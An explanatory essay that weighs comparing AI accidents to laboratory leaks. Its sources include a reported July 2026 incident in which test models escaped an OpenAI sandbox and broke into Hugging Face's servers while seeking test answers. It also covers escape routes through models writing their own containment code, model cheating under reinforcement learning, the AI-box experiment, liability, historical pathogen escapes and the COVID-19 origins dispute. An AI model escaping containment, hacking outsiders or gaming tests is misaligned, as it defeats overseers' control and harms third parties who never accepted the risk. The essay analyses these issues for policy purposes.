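# Lab-Leak and Containment-Failure Comparisons for AI Accidents

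## What the lab-leak comparison says about AI accidents

The lab-leak comparison likens an AI accident to the escape of something dangerous, usually a virus, from a laboratory whose staff were careless but meant no harm. The CNN reporter Hadas Gold gave a short version in *What went wrong* in July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. She wrote that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict regulations against leaks and escapes, while no such rules exist to stop AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from escaping in a similar way.

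Other writers have been blunter. Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, wrote in the Washington Examiner that AI has already had its own "lab leaks" (*On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, 2026). The virologist Angela Rasmussen retold the AI companies' breaches as a string of virus escapes (*Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, 2026).

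People who use the comparison mostly want their audience to hold AI companies responsible for what they build. One question is whether it has that effect. Another is whether it divides audiences by party, because many Americans now connect the phrase "lab leak" with a disputed account of how COVID-19 began, which Republicans accept more readily than Democrats.

People imagined dangerous machines behind barriers long before COVID-19. In 1984 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky warned that people who let their servants, including machines, choose how to reach a goal expose themselves to "accidents and incidents". Later writers on AI risk discussed keeping an AI "in a box". In 2002 one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, played a boxed AI in typed conversations and persuaded two volunteers, who were playing its guards, to let it out. People imagined that a boxed AI, unlike a virus in a laboratory,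 would want to leave.

### The parts of the comparison

Spelled out in full, the comparison has seven parts, and each needs a counterpart on the AI side.

| Part | In a virus laboratory | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | An institute that studies pathogens | A developer that trains and tests models |
| Dangerous thing | A virus, collected or altered there | A model, often an unreleased one |
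| Barrier | Sealed rooms, controlled air pressure | A sandbox |
| Lapse | A worn seal, a skipped procedure | An unnoticed software flaw, an open connection |
| Release | The virus leaves in the air or in a worker's body | The model reaches the open internet |
| Outsiders | People who live nearby | Companies whose servers the model enters |
| Keeper | The institute | The developer |

The laboratory comparison matters because it covers dangers that arise before a product launches. AI companies use and test models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them, a practice called internal deployment. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong before the July 2026 breach, drew the comparison for this reason. A car manufacturer can drive a faulty prototype on its own grounds without hurting pedestrians outside, but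 a pathogen can escape from a biology laboratory if staff stop monitoring the air pressure. The essay likens AI companies to the biology laboratory because they already give unreleased models important work, such as writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests.

One reader of the essay objected that an aircraft would be a better comparison, because engineers can test the components indoors but somebody eventually has to fly the whole plane, which can then damage whatever is below. The essay's author replied that a test flight doesn't convey the possibility that a company might breach containment irreparably. Unlike a crashed plane, a pathogen may keep spreading after the laboratory has fixed the leak.

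The Economist's *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* (2026) draws a policy conclusion from the same fact about internal deployment. Several heads of AI companies had proposed that developers test their own models and withhold any they could not verify as safe. This would protect the public from released models, but not from a model that attacks outsiders during testing.

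The barrier in the AI case is usually a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model under test can reach. Gold explains that developers often remove a model's safety guardrails inside the sandbox to measure everything the model can do, so the sandbox has to make up for the missing guardrails. Its isolation may also be incomplete. OpenAI's sandbox had a narrow network connection through which the models could install software. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that firmer isolation might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug in by hand.

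Even so, the two barriers differ in kind, because a model can help build its own containment and a virus cannot. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* considers several escape routes, including one in which a model exploits its role in writing the code that contains it.

The important point about the outsiders is that they never agreed to the risk. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, stresses this in *Downwind of the Labs* (2026), although his own comparison is with a chemical plant. When a large cloud provider fails, its customers suffer, but they chose the provider and signed a contract that allows for downtime. When a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled roughly 8.5 million systems, the organisations directly affected had at least chosen to install the product. Hugging Face, which Mogull describes as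 "downwind", had no agreement with OpenAI about the test that hit it.

### Accident, misuse and misalignment

Writers on AI risk commonly sort harms by intent. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for instance to write malware. An accident is harm that nobody intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that did much to establish the term, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims or methods that its developer did not intend.

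These terms overlap, and authors define them differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses three main categories of risk, which are misuse, misalignment, and harms that arise as AI spreads through social systems. It instead treats accidents, along with competitive pressure and corporate indifference, as amplifiers that make every other risk more likely and more severe. Under the definitions above, most harm from misalignment would also count as accidental, because the developer did not want it.

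People also disagree about who should set the standard. If misalignment means departing from what the developer intended, the developer decides what counts as misalignment. The expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) asked whether companies or governments should decide this, and in which countries.

The lab-leak comparison applies to AI accidents. It excludes misuse, because in a leak nobody steals the virus or releases it on purpose. It is also no help in understanding misalignment, because a virus has no aims and passes through any gap in containment.

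A model that breaks out may be pursuing a goal. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research organisation, says in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that the models in the July 2026 breach were looking for the answers to a test, and that no one had told them to break out or hack anybody. It calls this a demonstration of misalignment. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, took a calmer view in Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI* (2026). The two positions are closer than they look, because a model can try to finish its test in ways its developer would have forbidden without having any plan against people.

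The danger also does not depend on whether the AI intended harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a scenario called sudden loss of control, in which a single AI takes actions that end in catastrophe. Chin marks competence as essential in this scenario and intent as variable, meaning that the AI must be able to make plans and carry them out but need not intend the result.

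So "accident, not intent" can describe the company's role in an incident without describing the model's. OpenAI did not mean to attack Hugging Face, but the models did mean to take the steps that amounted to an attack, in whatever sense a model means to do anything.

Containment for a capable AI model has to guard against deliberate attempts to get out, as well as ordinary wear and human error. Unlike a virus, such a model might look for weaknesses in its containment to reach a goal outside it. Mogull therefore advises companies to use isolation that treats the agent as an adversary.

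The model's aim also complicates the question of fault, because people can blame the model as if it were a person. But it perhaps complicates the question less than it seems to, because developers help shape that aim. They train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks, and Gold reports that every leading model the UK's AI Security Institute had recently tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told her that models weigh the consequences of their actions only if someone trains them to. A company that trains for persistence, knows that its models cheat and then removes the guardrails has contributed to the model's aim as well as to the weakness in containment.

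### Cause, blame and payment

A listener who accepts the comparison might conclude that the company caused the harm, that it deserves blame, or that it should pay. In everyday speech, "responsible" covers all three, but a person can hold any one of these views without the others.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A company that built a model, ran it and set up its sandbox is part of the cause of what the model does, even if it could not have known better. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears "primary responsibility", and for misalignment they name the AI system itself. They mean this as a guide to where to intervene, but a reader who mistook it for a moral verdict would excuse the developer.

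Blame also requires that the company knew or should have known of the danger, and could have done something about it. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that the term "accident risk" absolves the people who research, develop and deploy the technology, when "they should have known better". He wrote that he expected "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment".

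Several readers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into a shop. John Wentworth said the word made him think of industrial accidents, where the risk was painfully obvious and nobody had dealt with it.

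The critics seem right that in ordinary English, at least for products, "accident" does not imply that no one is to blame. But Shah agreed that it does suggest this outside the deployment of a technology or product. It is unclear whether an internal test of an unreleased model counts as deployment in this sense. For such a test, the lab-leak comparison may convey something that "accident" alone does not, namely that someone had a duty to contain the model and failed to carry it out. However, these are a few specialists' intuitions about the word, and they are poor evidence of how the public understands it.

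Rune Kvist, who heads a firm that insures AI companies, told The Economist that American law relies on intention. If no human intended a hack, there may be no crime, and the victim's ability to sue for damages is also limited. A company could then bear much of the blame and pay nothing. Gabriel Weil, of the Institute for Law and AI, proposes strict liability instead, under which whoever carries on a dangerous activity is liable for the harm it causes, without anyone having to prove carelessness. The law already treats keepers of wild animals this way, so the owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was a good one.

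Krueger had a further worry about the word "accident" that applies equally to the lab-leak comparison. He granted that Shah had a point about blame, but feared that people would take the remedy to be more careful developers and overlook the incentives that make developers careless. Cappos told Gold that no company wants to bear the cost of security controls unless its competitors bear it too. A story about one laboratory and one keeper draws little attention to such competition. It directs blame well if the fault lies mainly with a single company, but too narrowly if the fault lies largely in the competition or with governments that left it alone.

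### How a comparison carries a conclusion

A speaker making a comparison names a familiar case, about which the audience already has a settled opinion, and matches its parts to those of the new case. The audience then applies that opinion to the new case, often without anyone stating it. Gold compared AI companies, which lack strict rules, with virus laboratories, which have them, so she did not have to write that AI companies need such rules.

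The choice of comparison therefore affects which rules and risks people consider. Comparing AI to a wild animal suggests a rule about who pays for the damage. Mogull's comparison to a chemical plant draws on a century of experience in which either the industry regulated itself or governments eventually did it, "bringing a sledgehammer instead of a screwdriver". The virus laboratory suggests rules about handling and raises the possibility that the effects of a single escape might never end. But a wild animal, unlike a virus, may want to escape, which makes it a better comparison for an AI that might want to as well.

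A conclusion about lab leaks applies to AI accidents only if the feature that supports it is present in both. Both can harm outsiders who never consented to the risk, so the argument that a developer's risks are not a private matter applies to AI too. The fear of unstoppable spread has less support. A virus copies itself in the bodies it infects and nobody can switch it off, whereas a model needs computers to run on. The damage in the July 2026 breach appears to have been limited, according to the Center for AI Safety, even though the models were loose for several days before OpenAI noticed. A more capable model might copy itself to machines that its developer does not control, but showing that would require evidence about AI rather than viruses.

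Listeners can also draw conclusions the speaker didn't intend. "Lab leak" brings to mind one particular alleged leak and the dispute over it and over gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. A listener who thinks careless scientists caused the pandemic may be quick to see careless engineers in the AI case. Someone who thinks the virus came from animals may take the phrase as a sign of the speaker's political camp and stop listening. If so, the comparison would be polarizing, moving supporters of the two parties in opposite directions or one group much more than the other. Gold's version kept the virus, the laboratory and the rules but mentioned neither COVID-19 nor a "lab leak". A speaker can therefore make the comparison without the phrase, though an audience that remembers the pandemic may think of it anyway.

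## Real laboratory escapes and who was held responsible

Dangerous microbes escaped from laboratories many times before COVID-19, so people who compare AI accidents to lab leaks have older cases to draw on. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 29 caused deaths. Investigators traced four well-known escapes to laboratories in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union; Birmingham and Pirbright, in England; and Beijing. They had more trouble working out who was at fault, and few people were punished.

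### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, and Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American agencies suspected spores had leaked from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues settled the question in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), using maps and weather records. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital files, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with relatives and an official list of the dead. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. For 66 of the 77, including some survivors, they could work out where the patient had probably spent the days of the first week of April. Sixty of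 these had worked or lived in a narrow strip running four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five of the patients were army reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at a base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed the wind blowing along the strip for most of that day, and very rarely during the rest of the month. The first people fell ill on 4 April. Meselson and colleagues therefore concluded that a cloud of spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April. They estimated that it weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

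What went wrong inside the compound is much less certain. In 1994 Meselson and colleagues wrote that the cause of the release was still unknown. The usual story is that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it before the machinery ran again. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline this story, but he was repeating what he had overheard from colleagues, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. The story is plausible but second-hand, although Dhawan and colleagues tell it as fact.

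More people may have died because the military stayed silent. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release, and the case table that Meselson and colleagues compiled shows that at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that the local health authorities might have saved more people if someone had told them what had escaped. Once they knew the disease, they gave antibiotics to patients' households, vaccinated most of the eligible adults in the worst-hit district, and warned people against uninspected meat, while police shot stray dogs.

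The denial lasted thirteen years. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented the meat story in the United States, and several scientists who later joined Meselson's investigation thought it was plausible but needed more evidence. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was the cause. The chairman of Yeltsin's committee on biological and chemical disarmament later said he doubted it. The Russian government compensated the families of the dead, using a list of 68 names drawn from KGB records, but nobody appears to have stood trial.

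### Birmingham, Beijing and Pirbright

The Birmingham smallpox escape killed one person, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) covers the escape in a single line. Parker fell ill in August 1978. It was hard to deny that the laboratory was the source, because the last natural case of smallpox anywhere had occurred in Somalia the year before.

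An official inquiry led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that Parker had caught the virus from the laboratory, possibly through a service duct, though experts have since disputed the route. The inquiry also found that a government advisory group had inspected the laboratory and let the work continue despite the poor facilities. Henry Bedson, the virologist in charge, killed himself a few days before Parker died. The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university, but magistrates acquitted it. Parker's husband received £25,000 in compensation in 1981.

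Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS in the spring of 2004 and passed it on. The mother of one of the researchers died. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists 747 people exposed and 11 cases, and attributes the escape to a procedural error. China's health ministry found that staff had treated the virus to kill it, then taken it out of a high-security laboratory without checking that the treatment had worked.

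SARS was not spreading anywhere else at the time, so once doctors diagnosed the patients, their connection with the institute stood out. The public announcement came about four weeks after the first researcher fell ill. That was faster than at Sverdlovsk, but SARS spreads from person to person and anthrax generally doesn't, so a four-week delay could have done far more damage. The ministry took action against five officials, and the director of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, which ran the institute, resigned. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of the people in charge losing their jobs.

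The August 2007 escape at Pirbright harmed cattle rather than people. Blacksell and colleagues class it as an engineering failure. Wastewater containing foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old, damaged drains and contaminated nearby farms. Scientists identified the source within days because the sick animals carried a laboratory strain that no longer circulated on farms. But investigators couldn't say for certain who had released the virus into the drains, because a government research institute and a private vaccine company, Merial, shared the site and both worked with that strain. People on the site had known for years that the drains needed work but had not agreed on who should pay for it.

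Nobody faced prosecution over Pirbright. The government paid farmers for the animals it slaughtered. Other farmers sued over money they lost when officials banned the movement of livestock, but the High Court dismissed their claims in 2009 because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. Gabriel Weil's proposal of strict liability for AI developers would face the same problem if courts kept that limit, because many people harmed by an AI accident might lose only money or working time.

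### What the surveys count

Blacksell and colleagues distinguish laboratory-acquired infections, which workers or students catch through laboratory activity, from escapes, in which a pathogen unintentionally leaves containment. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes between 2000 and 2021. The eight deaths don't include the researcher's mother in Beijing, who had not worked in the laboratory. Using that figure as the death toll of laboratory accidents therefore leaves out victims outside the laboratory, who are the people the lab-leak comparison is about.

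Most of the 16 escapes infected nobody, or only a few people or animals. But in one of them, in 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that normally spreads from livestock. That is more than thirty times the number of laboratory infections in the whole review. An average over all the escapes would therefore be of very little use in predicting how many people the next one might infect.

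Other surveys use different definitions and get very different totals. Manheim and Lewis included deliberate releases but counted only the more dangerous pathogens. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites official American reports, and *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) analyses official Canadian ones.

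| Survey | Place and period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksell and colleagues | Worldwide, 2000–2021 | Published infections of laboratory staff and students | 309 |
| Blacksell and colleagues | Worldwide, 2000–2021 | Published escapes | 16 |
| Manheim and Lewis | Worldwide, 1975–2016 | Accidental or deliberate exposures to high-risk pathogens | 71 |
| Dhawan and colleagues | Worldwide, 1901–2024 | Reported laboratory leaks | 70 |
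| *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* | United States, 2004–2010 | Release reports to the Centers for Disease Control | 639 (11 with infections) |
| El Jaouhari and colleagues | Canada, 2016–2021 | Exposure incidents that led to infection | 9 |

The published record misses many laboratory incidents, and the gap is clearest in Canada. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in nearly 22 years of publications, while official reports list nine incidents in about six years. Manheim and Lewis compared their own list of 71 events with a 2019 review of the medical literature, which had included only three of them. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, which probably has more to do with how much Americans report and publish than with how careless they are.

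People have good reasons not to report laboratory accidents. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers expect blame even if they took every proper precaution, that laboratories may lose funding, and that governments worry about their reputations. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023). Some laboratory infections also go unrecognised, because a technician with a common illness may have caught it at work or elsewhere. Severe cases are overrepresented in the record because they are harder to overlook.

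Accounts of even the famous cases differ. Manheim and Lewis give either six or eleven community infections for the Beijing SARS escape, depending on the source, and place it in a laboratory at the second-lowest biosafety level. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* dates the Chinese SARS cases to 2003, lists four of them, and places them in a laboratory one level higher. Manheim and Lewis also misclassify smallpox, a virus, as a bacterium.

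Calculating a leak rate also requires a count of laboratories, and nobody has a good one. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* puts the number of laboratories at the second-highest biosafety level at several thousand worldwide, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008, but notes that there is no official global figure. Blacksell and colleagues see signs that accidents have become rarer since the surveys of the mid-twentieth century, but warn that their own data may capture only a small fraction of them. The history shows that laboratories leak and that the worst leaks can be very large, but not how often leaks happen. There is therefore no reliable rate to support a claim that AI companies contain their models better or worse than virologists contain viruses.

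### Where the blame fell

In these cases, causing the harm, deserving blame for it and paying for it were often separate matters. The Birmingham inquiry decided that the laboratory had caused Parker's death, but a court declined to convict the university, and her husband received money anyway. At Pirbright, everybody knew which site the virus had come from, and taxpayers paid for the slaughtered animals. At Sverdlovsk, the government that paid the families was not the one that had run the compound. Someone who knew this history might well accept that an AI accident was a lab leak and still expect the company to escape the consequences.

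Whom to blame for Sverdlovsk depends on how far back one looks. If Alibekov's story is right, a worker forgot a filter. *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*, in The National Interest, reports that the technician who removed the filter left a note saying it needed replacing, which shifts the blame to whoever should have acted on the note. Dhawan and colleagues report that workers had complained about clogged filters, spores in the air and neglected maintenance checks, which points to the officers in charge. Above the officers was a state that kept an anthrax plant beside a crowded residential district and then hid the result. These explanations can all be true, but an inquiry that stopped at the filter would have blamed the person with the least power to make the plant safe.

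The surveys can similarly be misread as blaming clumsy staff. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of laboratory infections to "procedural errors", but they include inadequate training and badly chosen protective equipment in that term, and those are usually management's responsibility. If an AI company attributed a containment failure to human error, it would likewise be unclear whether the engineer had simply made a mistake or the company had made that mistake likely. And if companies regularly blame engineers, engineers will report less, as laboratory workers do.

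Secrecy worked best where the public could believe an innocent explanation. Anthrax had occurred naturally among livestock around Sverdlovsk since before the 1917 revolution, so the meat story was credible even to foreign scientists. Smallpox in 1978 had no such explanation, and SARS in April 2004 and an old laboratory strain on a Surrey farm had only weak ones. COVID-19 resembles Sverdlovsk in that a natural origin was credible from the start. The Soviet military also had an unusually strong motive to lie, since admitting the leak would have drawn attention to a weapons programme that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibited. AI companies have weaker motives, mostly reputation and lawsuits, but they may have a credible cover story, since a break-in by an escaped model can look at first like the work of human hackers.

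### Sverdlovsk as an argument about AI

The best-known use of Sverdlovsk in AI safety writing is in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two colleagues. One chapter, also posted online as *Organizational Risks*, argues that catastrophes can happen even without malice or competitive pressure. It cites the explosion of the Challenger space shuttle, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the Sverdlovsk anthrax release. This argument is nearly the opposite of Krueger's worry about the incentives that make developers careless. If it is right, ending the race between AI companies would not be enough to make them safe.

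Sverdlovsk is a weaker example than they suggest. They write that investigations traced the release to a procedural failure and poor maintenance, but Meselson and colleagues, whom they cite for the death toll, left the cause open. They also say that the facility faced no significant competitive pressure because the state ran it. The facility, Compound 19, was free of commercial pressure, but it produced anthrax for weapons during the Cold War, so it existed because of intense military competition.

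These problems barely affect the chapter's larger argument, because the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is only a one-paragraph illustration of it. The argument rests on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are normal in complex systems, where small faults combine in ways nobody planned for. At Three Mile Island, for instance, a maintenance tag hung over the indicator lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. Hendrycks and his colleagues add that engineers understand AI systems much less well than reactors. They propose a strong safety culture, a habit of questioning whether things are as they should be, and close study of near misses, all modeled on nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

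The Sverdlovsk leak was not much like the kind people usually have in mind. Meselson and colleagues found no evidence that anyone caught anthrax from another person. A limited quantity of spores blew over people downwind, and the danger ended once the spores had settled and the last of those exposed had fallen ill. A toxic cloud from a chemical plant, which is Mogull's comparison, would act the same way. An argument about responsibility to outsiders doesn't need a biological accident, but it does need one that reaches people who never accepted the risk, so Chernobyl is a suitable comparison and Challenger mostly isn't.

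The chapter relies more on biology in two other passages, one of which concerns release. Anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, so after a leak or theft the developer may have no way to get the model back. A contagious virus is therefore a better comparison than a reactor, and the SARS escape in Beijing is a better precedent than the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk. But the argument depends on how easily people can copy software, which readers can check without knowing anything about SARS.

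The other passage uses the virology term "gain-of-function" for experiments in which researchers deliberately train an AI to be harmful to study the danger. Hendrycks and his colleagues accept that such work can be useful but want strict safety procedures and oversight for it. Virology is the natural source for this comparison because reactor operators don't build more dangerous reactors to study them. Sverdlovsk isn't an example of gain-of-function research, though. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) found no sign that Soviet scientists had genetically engineered the strain.

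Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, uses Sverdlovsk only as one entry in a list of disasters that includes Chernobyl and the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife. The list supports the claim that nuclear power, aviation, risky biology and advanced AI could each kill thousands of people within months. Ortega concludes that AI companies should report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, as firms in the other industries already must under various rules. Most of this argument could be made with any one of those industries. Biology matters mainly for the worst case, because Ortega cites an estimate that a single escaped pathogen could kill tens of millions, and only something that spreads by itself could do that.

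Ortega cites a laboratory leak, but the proposed rules cover only models that a company has released to the public. A footnote mentions internal deployment as a possible extension. The rules would therefore not cover a model that broke out during testing, before release, although that is the AI accident that most resembles Sverdlovsk.

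## The COVID-19 origins dispute and how party shapes belief in a lab leak

Investigators eventually traced the best-known laboratory escapes to their source, but nobody has done so for COVID-19. The first known outbreak began in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus reached people from animals or through a research accident, and in the United States the disagreement also follows party lines.

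### The two hypotheses

On the natural-origin view, a bat coronavirus passed to people, probably through another animal that traders sold for meat or fur. The lab-leak view covers several possibilities. A researcher might have caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples from bats or handling those samples in a laboratory, or the virus might have come from gain-of-function research. Only the last possibility involves an engineered virus, and none involves a weapon. US intelligence agencies agree that nobody made the virus as a bioweapon, according to a 2025 article in Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site.

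The best evidence for a natural origin comes from the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. In 2022 the biologist Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of about 150 people who fell ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. Traders there sold live wild mammals, including raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. Swabs from stalls in the part of the market where traders sold these animals contained genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs. SARS set a precedent when it reached people through the wildlife trade around 2002.

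Sceptics answer that doctors looked hardest for cases near the market, which could have produced some of the clustering. A swab with traces of both the virus and an animal doesn't prove that the animal was infected, because an infected shopper could have coughed on the stall. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, but the live mammals were gone before investigators could test them. Anthony Fauci, who led the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases until 2022, said at an intelligence briefing in June 2021 that Beijing's quick clean-up of the market might have destroyed key evidence, according to declassified notes described in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (DiResta, 2026).

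The case for a research accident starts with the outbreak's location in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology was a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2018 the institute joined American partners in a grant proposal called DEFUSE, which planned to combine parts of related coronaviruses and see which changes helped them grow in human-like cells. The plan included adding a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps the COVID-19 virus infect people and that its closest known relatives lack. DARPA, the US defence research agency, rejected the proposal. Defenders of a natural origin point out that more distant coronaviruses have evolved such sites naturally, and that nobody has shown the institute had a virus close enough to serve as the starting material.

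In *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, Weissman (2026), a physicist at the University of Illinois, tries to put numbers on this case. He first estimates how likely each kind of event was in 2019, before considering where it happened. In roughly twenty years, one earlier human disease from this group of viruses, SARS, had come from animals, so he puts the yearly chance of another at 1 in 20. For a leak, he multiplies an 80% chance that work like DEFUSE went ahead, a 10% chance that it produced a virus that spread well, and a 10% chance that such a virus escaped within a year. He puts the result at about 1 in 140, which makes a natural origin seven times as likely as a leak at the outset.

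He then considers the location. If the virus leaked from this research, he gives an 80% chance that the first outbreak would be in Wuhan. If it came from animals, he gives 1%, because Wuhan has about 1% of the urban population of the countries where such viruses occur and is more than 1,000 kilometres from the bats that carry the closest relatives. The location favours a leak by 80 to 1, which changes the overall odds to 80 to 7, or about 11 to 1. He lowers this to about 5 to 1 to allow for doubt about the starting odds. He then raises the odds of a leak again because of the failure to find an animal host and some features of the virus's genes.

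Much of this depends on a few guesses. Weissman says the least certain is the 10% chance of producing a virus that spread well. If the true figure were 1%, the odds would fall from 11 to 1 to roughly even. Supporters of a natural origin would also object that his main observations leave out their best evidence, the cluster of cases around the market. He considers the market an unlikely starting point because Wuhan has an even smaller share of China's wildlife trade than of its population. He acknowledges that other people have done similar calculations and reached very different odds. The method is useful mainly because people who use it have to say which number they disagree about.

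### Where official bodies stand

US intelligence agencies are split, and most hold their views with low confidence. In 2023 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, while the FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. The Energy Department also favoured a laboratory accident by then, though officials described its confidence as low, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *White House posts COVID-19 'lab leak' webpage*. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it also judged a leak likely with "low confidence", according to CTV News' *White House touts COVID-19 'lab leak' theory on new website*. In intelligence work, low confidence means that the information is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful quality, so the CIA's change of view is only weak evidence for a leak.

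The World Health Organization (WHO) asked a panel of 27 outside experts to investigate the origins of COVID-19, which took them more than three years. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, published on 27 June 2025, called a natural origin in animals the "best supported hypothesis" (quoted in The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent*, 2025). The panel found no scientific evidence that anyone had deliberately altered the virus in a laboratory before it escaped. But it could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, a brief from the University of Minnesota.

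The panel lacked much of the information it needed. MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025) lists what WHO had requested from China: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. In *COVID's origins*, a *Nature* article, 23 of the 27 original panel members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source. Critics quoted by IPS (2025) thought the assessment added almost nothing to what independent investigators had found years earlier. Both could be right, but if most published studies concern the market and the laboratory's records remain closed, the published evidence will favour the market whether or not the virus began there.

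The White House claims much more certainty than its own agencies. On 18 April 2025 it replaced the government's COVID-19 information sites, which had covered vaccines, tests and treatment, with a page entitled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of COVID-19" (Stein, *'Lab Leak,' a flashy page on the virus' origins*, NPR, 2025). The page calls a "lab-related incident" involving gain-of-function research the most likely origin (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). FactCheck.org, a project of the University of Pennsylvania, objected to the certainty in *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025).

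Officials released more documents in 2026, but none settled the question. On 18 June, Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, published 67 items on the virus's origins and Fauci's role. In *Press Releases 2026* (2026), her office, ODNI, wrote that research Fauci's institute funded in Wuhan is "widely viewed" as the source of an "unintentional lab leak". Perhaps the most interesting item is a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, by U.S. Right to Know, reports that the laboratory's analysts concluded the Wuhan institute had all the conditions necessary for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that has sued for such records. The assessment supports the view that an accident could have happened, but it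 is not evidence that one did.

DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who considers both origins plausible, checked Gabbard's claims against the documents. American money did reach coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, but this was already public. None of the documents identifies an American-funded virus that became the COVID-19 virus. Some are evidence against the charge that Fauci steered the intelligence agencies. For instance, officials considered using him as an outside reviewer of their origins assessment but decided against it because he would appear to have a conflict of interest.

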